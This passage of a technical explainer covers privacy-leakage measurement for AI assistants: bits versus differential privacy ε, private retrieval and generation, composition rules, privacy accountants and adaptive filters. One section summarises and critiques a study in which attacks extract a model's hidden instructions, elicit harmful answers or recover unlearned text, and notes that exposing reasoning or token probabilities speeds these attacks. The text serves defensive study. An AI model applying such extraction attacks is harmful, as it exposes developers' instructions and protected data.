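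A budget of 100 bits for the whole dataset would therefore block the survey but permit exact answers about 100 people, whereas a budget of ε = 1 would permit the survey but no exact answers. The survey's ε stays at 0.1 however many people take part, because changing one person's record affects only that person's answer. Bits measure how much the release reveals about the whole dataset, while ε limits how much it can reveal about any one person beyond what everyone else's data already reveals.

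The measured leakage depends on the formula here too. By min-entropy, the survey leaks 0.07 bits per person and 70,000 bits in total. As with the list of a thousand passwords, the total describes the chance of guessing the entire list, and that chance remains negligible.

### Converting epsilon into bits

*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) describes a differentially private algorithm as a channel from the data to the output, so the tools for measuring leakage in bits apply to it. If everyone else's records are fixed, each row of the channel's table stands for one possible value of the remaining record. Under ε-differential privacy, the largest entry in each column is at most e^ε times that column's entry in any row. Since each row adds up to 1, the column maxima add up to at most e^ε. The capacity theorem then limits the leakage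 about that person to log₂ e^ε, or about 1.44 × ε bits. *Differential Privacy* (Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, 2011) proves this bound on min-entropy leakage for every prior.

For the whole dataset, they prove that *u* people with *v* possible values each leak at most

*u* × log₂( *v* e^ε / (*v* − 1 + e^ε) )

bits of min-entropy. Randomised response reaches this limit exactly when *v* = 2 and both answers are equally likely. The bound grows with the number of people, and Barthe and Köpf (2011) show that no bound on whole-dataset leakage can depend on ε alone. They construct ε-differentially private channels whose leakage grows with the number of possible inputs.

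Shannon leakage is much smaller when ε is small. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* gives a limit of ε²/8 + δ × ln 2 nats per person for independent yes-or-no records with even odds. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, this is 0.0018 bits, and halving ε cuts it to a quarter. If δ is nonzero and records can be arbitrarily large, the leakage has no limit, because a system that reveals a whole record with probability δ leaks about δ times the record's size.

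### Why a limit in bits doesn't limit epsilon

If an assistant sends the travel site a random six-digit number that is *not* the door code, the site can rule out one code in a million. This leaks 0.0000014 bits by min-entropy, but ε is infinite because the assistant could never send that number if it were the code. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues use a similar channel to show that leakage can approach zero while ε grows without limit. They remark that the output that makes ε so large seems quite harmless.

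Other outputs with infinite ε are harmful. The assistant that sends the whole code in one run out of a million also has an infinite ε if δ = 0. If δ is about one in a million, both this assistant and the one that never reveals anything useful pass with ε = 0. In neither case does ε distinguish the two assistants. Their maximum pointwise leakage does, because it is 19.9 bits for the assistant that occasionally sends the code and 0.0000014 bits for the other.

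A limit on min-entropy leakage doesn't limit ε, because min-entropy leakage averages over outputs. Alvim and colleagues explain that an output that is very rare for one dataset and impossible for a neighbour barely changes the average, yet its privacy loss is infinite. Cuff and Yu show that a stricter limit in bits does imply the looser (ε, δ) form of differential privacy, provided it caps the Shannon leakage about each record, given all the others, for every possible distribution of the data. Even this cap never guarantees a finite ε with δ = 0.

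Differential privacy limits how much an output can tell an observer about one record when the observer already knows all the others. If records are correlated, as they are among relatives or friends, the output can reveal more to an observer who knows less.

### Private retrieval

Lahjouji and Colaco note that these privacy tools were designed for data at rest and one-time releases, while an agent interacts with live data over many steps. The tools most closely fit an agent that uses many people's records to answer questions, such as a hospital assistant asked which side effects patients report. Such an agent retrieves relevant records, then writes an answer, and designers can add randomness at either stage.

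*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does so between the two. Its method, DP-KSA, retrieves the documents most relevant to a question and has the model write a separate answer from each. It counts how many answers contain each word or word fragment and selects the *k* most common as keywords. Since each document affects only one answer, it can change each count by at most one. The gap between the counts of the last keyword selected and the first one left out can therefore shrink by at most two. If a noisy test finds a gap larger than two, the method releases the keywords; otherwise it releases none. The model then writes the final answer from only the question and any released keywords.

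Writing only from released keywords adds no privacy loss, however long the answer is. *BR-MoE* (Rezaei, 2026) proposes the same order of steps for traffic cameras. The system would reduce a minute of video to a few numbers, such as the average number of people walking, add noise and write a report from the noisy numbers. With two-second video segments, ε = 1 and a cap of six pedestrians, the typical noise would be 0.8 pedestrians. The guarantee would hide an event of about two seconds, but not everything a person did near the camera all day. The paper gives a design and a proof but no experimental results.

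A retrieval system can also add noise to the numerical vectors it uses to compare texts. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) reduces the number of coordinates in these vectors, limits their length to *c* and adds noise with standard deviation *c* × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε. For ε = 0.5 and δ = one in 100,000, the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate is 9.7 times the maximum length of the vector. Stronger privacy guarantees require more noise, which makes it harder to find the right documents.

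### Private text generation

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to be chosen. Private generation methods limit how much one person's document can change the logits before randomly choosing a token.

Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, do this for text based on a set of private reference documents. For each new token, their method works as follows:

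1. The model computes logits once without any reference, and once with each reference separately.
2. For each reference, the method subtracts the public logits from the private ones. It then clips every difference to lie between −*C* and *C*.
3. It averages the clipped differences over all *B* references and adds the average to the public logits.
4. It uses the public logits to draw up a shortlist of plausible tokens, slightly longer than the usual one so that it includes tokens the private references favour.
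5. It samples a token from the shortlist, adds it to the text and starts again.

Suppose the method writes a typical patient history from eight patients' notes with *C* = 1. The token "epilepsy" has a public logit of 2, but one patient's notes raise it to 9. Clipping reduces the difference from 7 to 1, and averaging over the eight patients reduces it to 1/8, so the token becomes at most 13% more likely relative to the others. If all eight patients' notes mention epilepsy, the token becomes 2.7 times as likely. The text can therefore reflect what many patients have in common but very little of what appears in only one patient's notes.

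Clipping only the difference between the private and public logits is the main improvement on an earlier method by Amin and colleagues, which clips the private logits themselves. The private logits mostly encode grammar and general knowledge, so clipping them tightly garbles the text. In a test with clinical notes, more than 95% of the differences already fell within a limit of about 1, while the older method needed a limit of about 8. Vinod and colleagues report the same text quality and privacy with 8 to 16 times less computation across medical, legal and commercial texts. Their method can write hundreds of tokens with less than ten times the computation of ordinary generation.

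Under the privacy guarantee, two reference sets are neighbours if one document in the first is blank in the second. With *C* = 1, eight references and the model's ordinary randomness, each token has an ε of at most 0.25. Over 500 tokens, simple addition gives a total ε of 125, while Vinod and colleagues' tighter accounting gives about 19 with δ = one in a million. An ε of 19 is a weak guarantee because an observer's belief could rise from one in a million to 99%. Under the same accounting, reducing the total to 1 would take about 120 references, and therefore 121 model computations per token.

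*Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) also clips and averages logits, then merges them with public ones, which halves the influence of each private example. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) limits Shannon leakage instead of ε. It predicts the next token correctly 30.9% of the time, compared with 31.0% without privacy protection and 24.4% for a public model. In exchange for this accuracy, its guarantee depends on a stated data distribution, whereas ε covers the worst case.

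### Treating ordinary replies as private

Ordinary language models choose tokens at random, so their replies may be somewhat private without any special method. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) analyses an agent that answers questions from a company database. The paper's main control is temperature, a number that divides all logits before the model turns them into probabilities. A higher temperature makes token choice more random.

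They assume that changing one record changes no logit by more than Δ. At temperature *T*, the privacy loss per token is then at most 2Δ/*T*, because a token's own score can shift by Δ/*T* and the total that scales all the probabilities can shift by as much again. For a message of *L* tokens the bound is

ε ≤ 2Δ*L* / *T*.

With Δ = 1 and *T* = 1, a reply of 100 tokens has a bound of 200, which is too large to be useful. Lowering the bound to 1 would require a temperature of 200. At that temperature, a token with a logit 20 points higher than another's would be only 1.1 times as likely, so the reply would be close to random words. As the temperature approaches zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely token, and the bound grows towards infinity.

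The assumption about Δ is a bigger problem than the length of the message. Vinod and colleagues enforce their limit by clipping, but Yang and Zhu neither measure Δ nor enforce a limit on it. If one patient's notes can raise the logit for "epilepsy" by 7, a calculation with Δ = 1 is wrong.

The neighbour relation also leaves out much of what an agent handles. It varies one record in the database and holds the user's prompt, the conversation, the shared memory and the agent's observations fixed. If the agent has already read a patient's file, the conversation may contain the diagnosis, and the guarantee for the next message doesn't cover that copy.

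Their version with a nonzero δ is also flawed because it checks tokens one at a time, whereas differential privacy has to hold for every set of tokens. Suppose a model with 100,000 tokens picks evenly from one half of them for one dataset and from the other half for its neighbour. It passes the token-by-token test with ε = 0 and δ = 1 in 50,000, yet its first token always reveals which dataset it used. The message bound above avoids this problem because it has δ = 0, and Alvim and colleagues prove that checking single outputs is enough in that case.

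Yang and Zhu also ran a small experiment with GPT-2, an early language model. They gave it two neighbouring databases of security incidents and asked for the most frequent type of attack. They sampled 250 replies at each of three lengths (2, 5 and 10 tokens), with temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0. The estimated privacy loss generally fell as the temperature rose, as the theory predicts. But one pair of databases can't establish a worst case, and the estimate has a ceiling because it adds a small constant to every count to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant were 1, the estimated loss from 250 samples could never exceed about 5.5, even if the two databases produced no replies in common.

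Finally, their method for choosing a temperature rewards privacy but sets no limit on ε. It can give up privacy whenever better answers outweigh the loss, which a budget is supposed to prevent.

### One user and no crowd

The survey and the patient histories are useful because many people contribute and nobody needs to know what any one of them said. When an assistant books an appointment for one user, the clinic needs to know that user's department, which an average over other patients can't provide.

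In this setting, any two possible values of the user's data are neighbours, which is called local differential privacy. The assistant could apply randomised response to the clinic's four departments. At ε = 0.1 it would book the right one 27% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and at ε = 1 it would be right 48% of the time. Even at ε = 5 it would send one patient in fifty to the wrong department, and a booking could multiply the clinic's odds of one diagnosis over another by as much as 148.

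Hiding information works better when the recipient doesn't need it. *DP-MIND* (2026) reviews methods for protecting a user's prompt, many of which add noise to words or to the vectors that represent them. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) randomly changes characters before sending the prompt to a remote model, which tries to repair the text. The model can restore common words from context, but it restores sensitive details such as names little better than it restores random words. This could protect a door code in a message to the travel site, because nothing else in the message helps to reconstruct it. But a recipient that needs to act on the diagnosis can't do so if the noise hides it.

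The same conflict arises in DP-Fusion, which Yang and Zhu describe briefly. It limits the influence of the sensitive words by blending the model's predictions with and without them. The tighter the limit, the more the assistant writes as if it had never read the diagnosis.

A client can also hide a user's question among fake versions of it. In *Ask in the Crowd*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) split the question into a beginning and an ending and add noise to the beginning. A small model on the user's device then writes several fake endings. The client adds noise to all the endings, real and fake, shuffles them and sends them to the remote model, which answers every version. Only the client knows which answer to keep. The researchers report that the answers are nearly as good as those to unprotected questions.

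The formal guarantee is harder to interpret. It limits privacy loss to ε times the distance between the vectors that represent the meanings of two questions. Questions about epilepsy and migraine may be close together and therefore hard to tell apart, while questions about epilepsy and a hotel booking may be far apart and easy to distinguish. The fake endings also improve the guarantee only when there are many of them. For two endings at distance 1, with ε = 1 and δ = one in 100,000, noise alone limits the loss to 1. Under the formula that Liu and colleagues give, nine fake endings yield a worse limit of 2.2, and it takes at least 173 to improve on noise alone.

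The assistant can hide what a user wants to know by adding fake questions, but adding fake actions is less practical. It could search the travel site for hotels suitable for each of the eight diseases without revealing which one the user has. It can't reasonably hide the department by booking appointments in all four and cancelling three.

The remaining option is to protect less. If the user accepts that the clinic will learn the department, only diagnoses within the same department need to count as neighbours. The ordinary booking then has ε = 0, because epilepsy and migraine always lead to the same neurology appointment. The booking doesn't help the clinic tell these diagnoses apart, but it still reveals that the user needs a neurologist.

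## How leakage adds up over several releases

Two releases can each leak nothing on their own and still reveal a secret together. Suppose the secret is a single bit *B*, such as whether the user has a certain illness. The assistant first sends a random bit *R*. Later it sends *B* XOR *R*, which is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. Whatever *B* is, either message alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it leaks 0 bits. But a recipient who has both messages can work out *B*. For example, if *R* was 1 and the second message is 0, the bits match, so *B* is 1.

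*Residual-Information Generalization Bounds Under Selective Privacy* (Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund, 2026) uses this example to show that a ledger can't just add up what each release leaks on its own. The door code can leak in the same way. If the assistant adds a random six-digit number to the code and sends the last six digits of the sum, the travel site learns nothing about the code. If the assistant later sends the random number too, the site can subtract it and recover all 19.9 bits.

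### The chain rule

Shannon leakage has an exact rule for this. If *S* is the secret and *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are two releases, then

I(*S*; *Y*₁, *Y*₂) = I(*S*; *Y*₁) + I(*S*; *Y*₂ | *Y*₁).

The last term is the leakage of the second release to someone who has already seen the first. It is the Shannon leakage of the second release, calculated with the observer's posterior after the first release as the new prior and averaged over all possible first releases. In the XOR example, an observer who knows *R* still considers both values of *B* equally likely, but the second message then reveals *B*. The first message therefore leaks 0 bits and the second leaks 1 bit.

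A conditional charge can also be smaller than what the release leaks on its own. If the clinic and the pharmacy share what they know, the pharmacy order adds only 1 bit to the clinic booking's 2, so the correct total is 3 bits, not the 5 that plain addition gave.

For longer transcripts, the ledger records how much each release leaks given everything the observer has already seen. Zamani and colleagues stress that this history must include every visible signal that depends on the data, not only the main outputs.

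How fast the total leakage grows depends on the limit set on each release's conditional charge. If every release may leak 1 bit, 100 releases may leak 100 bits. If the first may leak 1 bit, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, 100 releases may leak about 5.2 bits. If the limit starts at 1 bit and halves with each release, the total stays below 2 bits however long the interaction lasts, but the tenth release may leak only about 0.002 bits, far too little to answer a yes-or-no question.

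Conditional charges are hard to calculate because they depend on what the observer already believes. A designer would prefer to score each release separately and add the scores, but this is safe only under certain conditions.

### Independent releases

Kawamoto and colleagues call two channels independent if, for any given value of the secret, the output of one doesn't influence the output of the other. The booking and the pharmacy order meet this condition because each depends only on the diagnosis. The XOR messages don't, because both depend on *R* even when *B* is fixed.

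For independent releases, the sum of the separate Shannon leakages is an upper bound on the total leakage for any prior. The sum exceeds the total by the amount of information the outputs share. The pharmacy order determines the department, so the two releases share 2 bits, which is the difference between the sum of 5 bits and the total of 3 bits.

The min-entropy leakage from several releases can exceed the sum of their individual leakages. Suppose one user in ten has an illness, and the assistant sends two independent hints, each of which is right 90% of the time. Without a hint, an observer guesses "healthy" and is right 90% of the time. A single hint of "ill" makes illness and health equally likely, so one hint doesn't improve the observer's success rate and its min-entropy leakage is zero. But two hints of "ill" make illness 90% likely, so the observer should change the guess. Averaged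 over all possible pairs of hints, an observer who sees both guesses correctly 97.2% of the time. The two hints together therefore leak 0.11 bits, although either one alone leaks none.

Kawamoto and colleagues prove that the total min-entropy leakage of two independent releases is at most the sum of their individual leakages plus a correction. The correction is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the most likely secret's probability to that of the least likely possible secret. It is zero if all secrets are equally likely, and each further release adds it again. For *g*-leakage, the ratio is instead the attacker's best expected gain without any output divided by the smallest nonzero product of a prior probability and a gain.

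The correction can make the bound useless. In the illness example, the correction is log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits, while the true leakage is 0.11 bits. If one user in a hundred chooses 123456 as a door code and the rest choose evenly among the other codes, the correction is 13.3 bits per extra release, twice the 6.6 bits of min-entropy that such a code can leak in total.

Leaving out very rare values of the secret and adding a small allowance for the error can make the bound on total leakage much tighter. Kawamoto and colleagues give an example in which a secret has three values with probabilities of 1%, 49% and 50%, and ten independent releases together leak 0.13 bits. The uncorrected prior gives a bound of about 51 bits, but leaving out the 1% value reduces it to 0.74. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) derives even tighter bounds for independent releases.

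Capacities need no correction because they already cover every prior. The capacity of several independent releases is at most the sum of their capacities. This bound is simpler but often less accurate. In the ten-release example, the capacities add up to 4.1 bits. The sum can also overcount when all secrets are equally likely. For example, a hint about a yes-or-no secret that is right 90% of the time has a capacity of 0.85 bits. Two such hints together also have a capacity of 0.85 bits, because the second hint either agrees with the first or leaves both answers equally likely.

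Issa and colleagues point out that such rules let a designer usefully limit what an agent leaks without knowing what the recipient has learned elsewhere, provided that the other information is independent of the agent's release once the secret is fixed. This condition fails if the recipient already has the random number used to disguise the door code.

### Releases that depend on earlier ones

An agent's releases are rarely independent, because each message can depend on earlier messages and on the replies to them.

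*Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) proves a rule for this case using maximal leakage, which equals capacity when every value of the secret is possible. If the first step leaks at most *k*₁ bits, and the second leaks at most *k*₂ bits for every possible first output, then together they leak at most *k*₁ + *k*₂ bits. *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (2019) extends the rule to any number of steps.

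The total is correct in the XOR example because the second message's capacity is measured for every possible first output. If *R* is 1, the second message is always the opposite of *B*, so its capacity is 1 bit.

The calculation also has to account for what the agent remembers. Suppose the assistant sends the two messages in the opposite order, with *B* XOR *R* first and *R* second. Anyone who has seen the first message can work out *B* from *R*, so the second message again has a capacity of 1 bit, even though the assistant drew *R* at random without looking at *B*. A ledger based only on how the assistant chose *R* would record no leakage for the second message.

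Counting possible outputs avoids this mistake because a choice among *N* options reveals at most log₂ *N* bits at every step, whatever the agent remembers. Each XOR message has two possible values, so the ledger would record 1 bit for each. The total of 2 bits is more than the secret contains, but this method never underestimates the leakage.

### How many queries an attacker needs

If leakage added up at a fixed rate per query, a designer could calculate how long a secret would survive an attack. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a formula for this. Suppose each query leaks at most *I* bits of Shannon information about the attacker's target. Their theorem states that an attacker who wants an error probability of at most *p* needs at least

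log₂(1/*p*) / *I*

queries, even if each query depends on earlier replies.

They tested the idea on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attacks tried to extract a developer's hidden instructions, obtain harmful answers, or recover text that the researchers had made a model forget. Adaptive attacks revised their queries based on the model's replies, while non-adaptive attacks only paraphrased a prepared query. The attacker could see either the answer alone or the answer along with the model's written reasoning, its token probabilities, or both.

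Attacks took about a thousand queries when only the answers were visible, about a hundred when token probabilities were also visible, and a few dozen when the full reasoning was shown. Kaneko and Baldwin plotted the number of queries against the estimated leakage per query, using logarithmic scales on both axes. A slope of −1 would mean that doubling the leakage per query halves the number of queries. The average slope for each model was between −1.03 and −0.97 for adaptive attacks and between −0.32 and 0.26 for non-adaptive attacks. They write that none of the adaptive slopes differed significantly from −1, but their table lists a *p*-value of 0.039 for one of DeepSeek-R1's tasks, which is not surprising among so many tests.

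The experiments support the practical conclusion that showing an attacker more of the model's workings makes attacks much faster, but they don't establish the theorem. The slope tests whether the number of queries is inversely proportional to leakage, but any constant divided by *I* would produce the same slope. The estimates also measure how much a reply reveals about whether the attack succeeded, not how many bits of the hidden text have leaked. The estimation methods give lower bounds on leakage, so dividing by these estimates can make an attack look slower than it could be.

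The theorem fails in a simple case. Suppose the secret is one bit, both values are equally likely, and a single query returns it. The query leaks 1 bit, and the attacker then knows the secret for certain. Yet according to the formula, the attacker needs 6.6 queries to reach an error probability of 1%, and 20 to reach one in a million.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Fano's inequality requires the total leakage to be at least the secret's entropy minus the uncertainty that the permitted errors leave. For one bit and a 1% error probability, the minimum is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits, so one query is enough. Kaneko and Baldwin drop the secret's entropy from the inequality and get log₂(1/*p*), which grows without limit as *p* shrinks.

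This kind of logarithm does appear when every query returns a noisy answer to the same yes-or-no question. If each reply is independently right 90% of the time, an attacker can count the yes and no replies and pick the more common answer. Each additional reply by which that answer leads cuts the chance of error about ninefold, so a lead of three brings it below 1% and a lead of seven brings it below one in a million.

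Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a bound that does take the size of the secret into account. For a secret with *K* equally likely values, the attacker needs at least ((1 − *p*) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I* queries. For the door code and a 1% error probability, that is 18.7 / *I* queries. But the derivation assumes that the replies are independent once the secret is fixed, and the theorem is supposed to cover attackers who adapt.

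Adaptive attackers cause a more serious problem. Suppose an assistant holds a random 10-bit password and a random 20-bit record. It answers questions about single bits of the password and sends the record to anyone who supplies the whole password. An attacker can learn the password with ten queries and get the record with an eleventh, obtaining all 30 bits.

Given what the attacker knows before the attack starts, no single query leaks more than 1 bit on average. A question about the password leaks exactly 1 bit. An attempt to unlock the record with a guessed password succeeds only once in 1,024 tries, so it leaks 0.03 bits. By the proof's reasoning, 11 queries therefore leak at most 11 bits, and the theorem implies that an attack needs 20 queries to reach an error probability of one in a million. The actual attack takes 11 queries and never makes an error. The proof is wrong because it measures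 the leakage of every query against what the attacker knew at the start, but the last query leaks 20 bits to an attacker who has already learned the password.

Counting each query at its capacity fixes this. A question about one bit of the password has two possible answers, so it counts as 1 bit. The unlocking query can return any of 2²⁰ possible records or a refusal, so it counts as just over 20 bits. The total for all eleven queries is just over 30 bits, which covers the real leakage. This works because capacity bounds a query's leakage whatever the attacker already believes, including after the first ten queries.

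The ledger overcounts leakage from harmless events. Someone who types a wrong password learns almost nothing, but the attempt still uses 20 bits of the budget. The ledger could deduct less for such attempts only if it tracked what each recipient already knew.

### Adding privacy loss

Differential privacy needs composition rules because releases that seem harmless separately can reveal private information together. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer who regularly sees how many employees are receiving cancer treatment. Each count seems harmless, but if the count rises on the day a new employee starts, the employer can infer that the new employee has cancer. Adding independent noise to every count would hide the change, but repeated counts would gradually reveal more.

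Under basic composition, the values of ε add up. The probability of a series of independent outputs is the product of their probabilities, so the logarithms of the probability ratios add. A hundred releases with ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of 10. Any values of δ add up too, as *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) notes.

This also works if each release depends on earlier outputs, provided that the limit on ε holds whatever the earlier outputs were. The XOR messages show why that condition matters, because each has ε = 0 on its own, but the second has an infinite ε once the observer knows the first.

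Suppose the assistant answers the same yes-or-no question about one person a hundred times, using fresh randomised response at ε = 0.1 each time. Adding the ε values gives a total of 10, which is very pessimistic. Each answer is true with probability 52.5%, and its privacy loss is 0.1 if it is true and −0.1 if it is false. The total loss reaches 10 only if all hundred answers are true, which happens about once in 10²⁸ attempts. Steinke makes the same point about a different kind of noise.

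The total privacy loss is usually much closer to zero than the worst case. For any release with a given ε, the average loss is at most ε²/2 and its standard deviation is at most ε. Over a hundred releases at ε = 0.1, the average total is at most 0.5, with a standard deviation of at most 1. If the designer accepts a small failure probability δ, the guarantee doesn't have to cover extremely unlikely totals.

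Advanced composition turns this into a formula. For *k* releases that each have the same ε and no δ of their own, *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) gives the total as

ε × √(2*k* ln(1/δ)) + *k*ε × (e^ε − 1).

The first term allows for bad luck, and the second covers the steady upward drift. For a hundred releases at ε = 0.1 and δ = one in 100,000, the terms are 4.80 and 1.05, so the total is 5.85. Later work has reduced this total further:

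| Method | Total ε for 100 releases at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Basic composition (δ = 0) | 10 |
| Advanced composition, standard formula | 5.85 |
| Advanced composition, Steinke's version | 5.30 |
| Concentrated differential privacy, with Steinke's conversion | 4.73 |
| Exact optimum | 4.31 |

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) gives the exact optimal bound on the total. If each release is known only to have an ε of at most 0.1, no rule can guarantee a lower total, because repeated randomised response reaches this limit. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) extends the result to releases with different values of ε and proves that it still holds when the choice of each release depends on earlier outputs.

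Advanced composition helps most when there are many releases with a small ε. At ε = 0.1 and the same δ, Steinke's formula gives a lower total than simple addition only once there are at least 26 releases. At ε = 1 it takes 93 releases, and at ε = 2 or more the formula's total is never lower. An assistant that makes a dozen fairly revealing releases for one user gains nothing from advanced composition.

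If the two possible true answers to the question were equally likely at the start, an observer who goes with the majority of the same hundred answers is right about 69% of the time, which is 0.47 bits of min-entropy leakage. Each answer has a capacity of 0.07 bits, so adding the capacities gives 7 bits for a secret that contains only one. Adding the Shannon leakages gives only 0.18 bits.

### Privacy accountants

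A privacy accountant is a program that calculates the total privacy loss from a description of each release. Most accountants use one of two methods.

A Rényi accountant records a weighted average of how different the outputs are under two neighbouring datasets. If *P* and *Q* are the output probabilities under those datasets, the Rényi divergence of order α is

1/(α − 1) × ln( average of (*P*/*Q*)^α ),

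where the average is over outputs drawn from *Q*. A higher order gives more weight to rare, revealing outputs. For any fixed order, the divergences of successive releases add up. At the end, the accountant converts the total into ε for the chosen δ, tries several orders and keeps the lowest result. Concentrated differential privacy bounds the divergences of all orders at once. For the hundred releases in the table, the best order is about 5.4. The divergence there is at most 0.027 per release and 2.7 in total, and the conversion adds about 2.0 to give 4.73.

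The conversion loses some accuracy because a few averages can't describe the whole distribution of privacy losses. A numerical privacy-loss accountant keeps the entire distribution. After one randomised response at ε = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 with probability 52.5% and −0.1 with probability 47.5%. After two, it is 0.2 with probability 27.6%, zero with probability 49.9% and −0.2 with probability 22.6%. Combining losses this way is called convolution, and it gives the distribution after any number of releases. To find δ for a given ε, the accountant takes every total loss *Z* above ε, multiplies its probability by 1 − e^(ε − *Z*) and adds up the results. After a hundred such releases, δ is one in 100,000 at ε = 4.31.

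An accountant can give a total below 4.31 if it uses more information about the releases than their individual ε. Steinke compares two common ways of adding noise to a number. Laplace noise can give each release an ε of exactly 0.1. Gaussian noise with the same variance has no finite ε at δ = 0, but very large losses are so rare that the total for a hundred releases is about 2.9 at δ = one in 100,000.

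Privacy losses can vary continuously, so numerical accountants round them to a grid. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) distinguishes pessimistic rounding, which gives a valid upper bound on the privacy loss, from optimistic rounding, which underestimates it. Running both shows how much of the reported ε comes from rounding. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) also treats extreme losses that don't fit on the grid as infinite. It then uses the accountant in reverse to search for the smallest amount of noise that meets a chosen ε.

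Calculations of the total leakage have to be very precise. *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* (2026), which analyses data releases from the 2020 US census, advises keeping numerical errors far below δ/e^ε. For ε = 10 and δ = one in 100,000, that means far below one in two billion.

Numerical accountants are often called lossless because of how they combine and convert privacy losses, but their results still depend on the pair of worst-case distributions that the designer supplies. In *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, Bok (2026) studies a common method of private model training in which each step uses a random batch of fixed size. A lossless accountant needs one pair that covers every possible ε, and here that pair must combine two different worst cases. A Rényi accountant needs a pair that covers only one order at a time, so the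 pair can be less extreme. Bok finds that the Rényi total is lower in various training settings, but not all.

Neither kind of accountant can help much with an agent's ordinary messages. Both require the probability of each output under neighbouring datasets. Designers know these probabilities when they add the noise themselves, but not when a model writes freely. A single exact answer also has infinite ε, which makes the total infinite however little the other releases reveal. A ledger in bits can include both exact answers and releases with finite ε, because an exact answer can leak only a finite number of bits and a release with privacy loss ε leaks at most 1.44 × ε bits about one person's record.

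The composition rules for privacy loss also assume that the designer fixes the number of releases and the ε for each in advance. An agent that decides how much to reveal or when to stop as it goes needs a privacy filter, a rule that ends the interaction before the total privacy loss passes a fixed limit.

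## Adaptive agents: when to stop, and how to count agents that act in parallel or in sequence

Suppose the travel site asks the assistant a series of yes-or-no questions related to the diagnosis, such as whether the user needs a fridge for medicine. The assistant answers with randomised response. If a noisy reply is inconclusive, the site asks a different question. If a question matters for the booking, the assistant answers with a larger ε. The exchange ends when the site has the information it needs.

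With adaptive agents, the questions depend on earlier replies. So do the number of replies and their ε values, but the usual composition rules require the designer to fix both in advance. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that keeps asking until a noisy answer passes a threshold. The program could run for any length of time, so no fixed ε describes it.

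### Filters and odometers

Rogers and colleagues define two tools for adaptive interactions. A privacy filter enforces a budget by stopping the interaction early enough that all of it satisfies a fixed limit (ε, δ). A privacy odometer sets no limit, but after each release it reports an upper bound on the privacy loss so far. The probability that any of these bounds is too low is at most δ. With an odometer, a user can track the loss and choose a limit later.

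Adding up the ε values works for both tools, even if the agent picks each ε after seeing earlier outputs. Advanced composition, which gives lower totals for many small releases, is harder to adapt because its bound holds with high probability after a number of releases fixed in advance. If a random total has a one in 100,000 chance of exceeding its bound after any given release, it has a much larger chance of exceeding it at some point in a long interaction, and an agent that may stop at any time can stop at that point. Rogers and colleagues prove that in some cases an odometer must report higher totals for this reason, although the extra factor grows extremely slowly with the size of the dataset.

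A filter has to guard only one fixed limit, so it can avoid this cost. The 2016 filter still had large constants, which Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed. If every release has δ = 0, their filter lets the agent continue as long as

√(2 ln(1/δ) × *Q*) + *Q*/2 ≤ ε,

where *Q* is the sum of the squares of all the ε values, including that of the next release. This matches advanced composition, constants included, although the agent chooses each ε as it goes.

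Suppose the user sets a limit of ε = 5 with δ = one in 100,000 for the travel site's questions. This limit is weak, but it illustrates how the filter works. Solving the inequality gives a maximum *Q* of about 0.899. The assistant answers 60 questions at ε = 0.1, each adding 0.01, so *Q* reaches 0.60. It then answers the question about the fridge at ε = 0.5, which adds 0.25. Four more replies at 0.1 bring *Q* to 0.89. Another would bring it to 0.90, above the maximum, so the filter stops the assistant after 65 replies.

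If every reply had ε = 0.1, this filter would allow 89 of them. Plain addition would allow 50, and the 2016 filter only 41.

The numerical accountants that give the lowest totals for fixed releases don't automatically work as filters. An accountant might approve each of two possible second releases because either would keep the total within the limit if the agent had chosen it in advance. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) proves that an agent choosing between such releases after seeing the first output can exceed the limit in two steps. Simple measures avoid this problem by overestimating the loss. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) notes that a single number such as ε must generally do this to keep the guarantee provable.

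None of these filters can allow an exact clinic booking, because its ε is infinite. Adding capacities in bits does work as a filter. Suppose *b* bits remain and the agent makes a release with a capacity of *c* bits. Whatever that release is, the filter limits later releases to a total of *b* − *c* bits, so they can multiply the recipient's chance of guessing correctly by at most 2^(*b* − *c*). The release itself contributes a factor of at most 2^*c*, so the product of the two factors never exceeds 2^*b*. With the 6.6-bit limit on the door code, the assistant could send the travel site one choice among four options and another among sixteen, but would then have too little left for a yes-or-no answer.

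### What a filter may look at

Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, ask how much a filter gains from knowing more about the interaction. They distinguish three levels of information:

- At the specification level, the filter knows only the rules by which the system will choose its releases, so it has to decide in advance how many to allow.
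- At the mechanism level, it also knows which release methods the system has chosen so far, including the ε of each. The filters described above use this level.
- At the realisation level, it also knows the actual requests and outputs.

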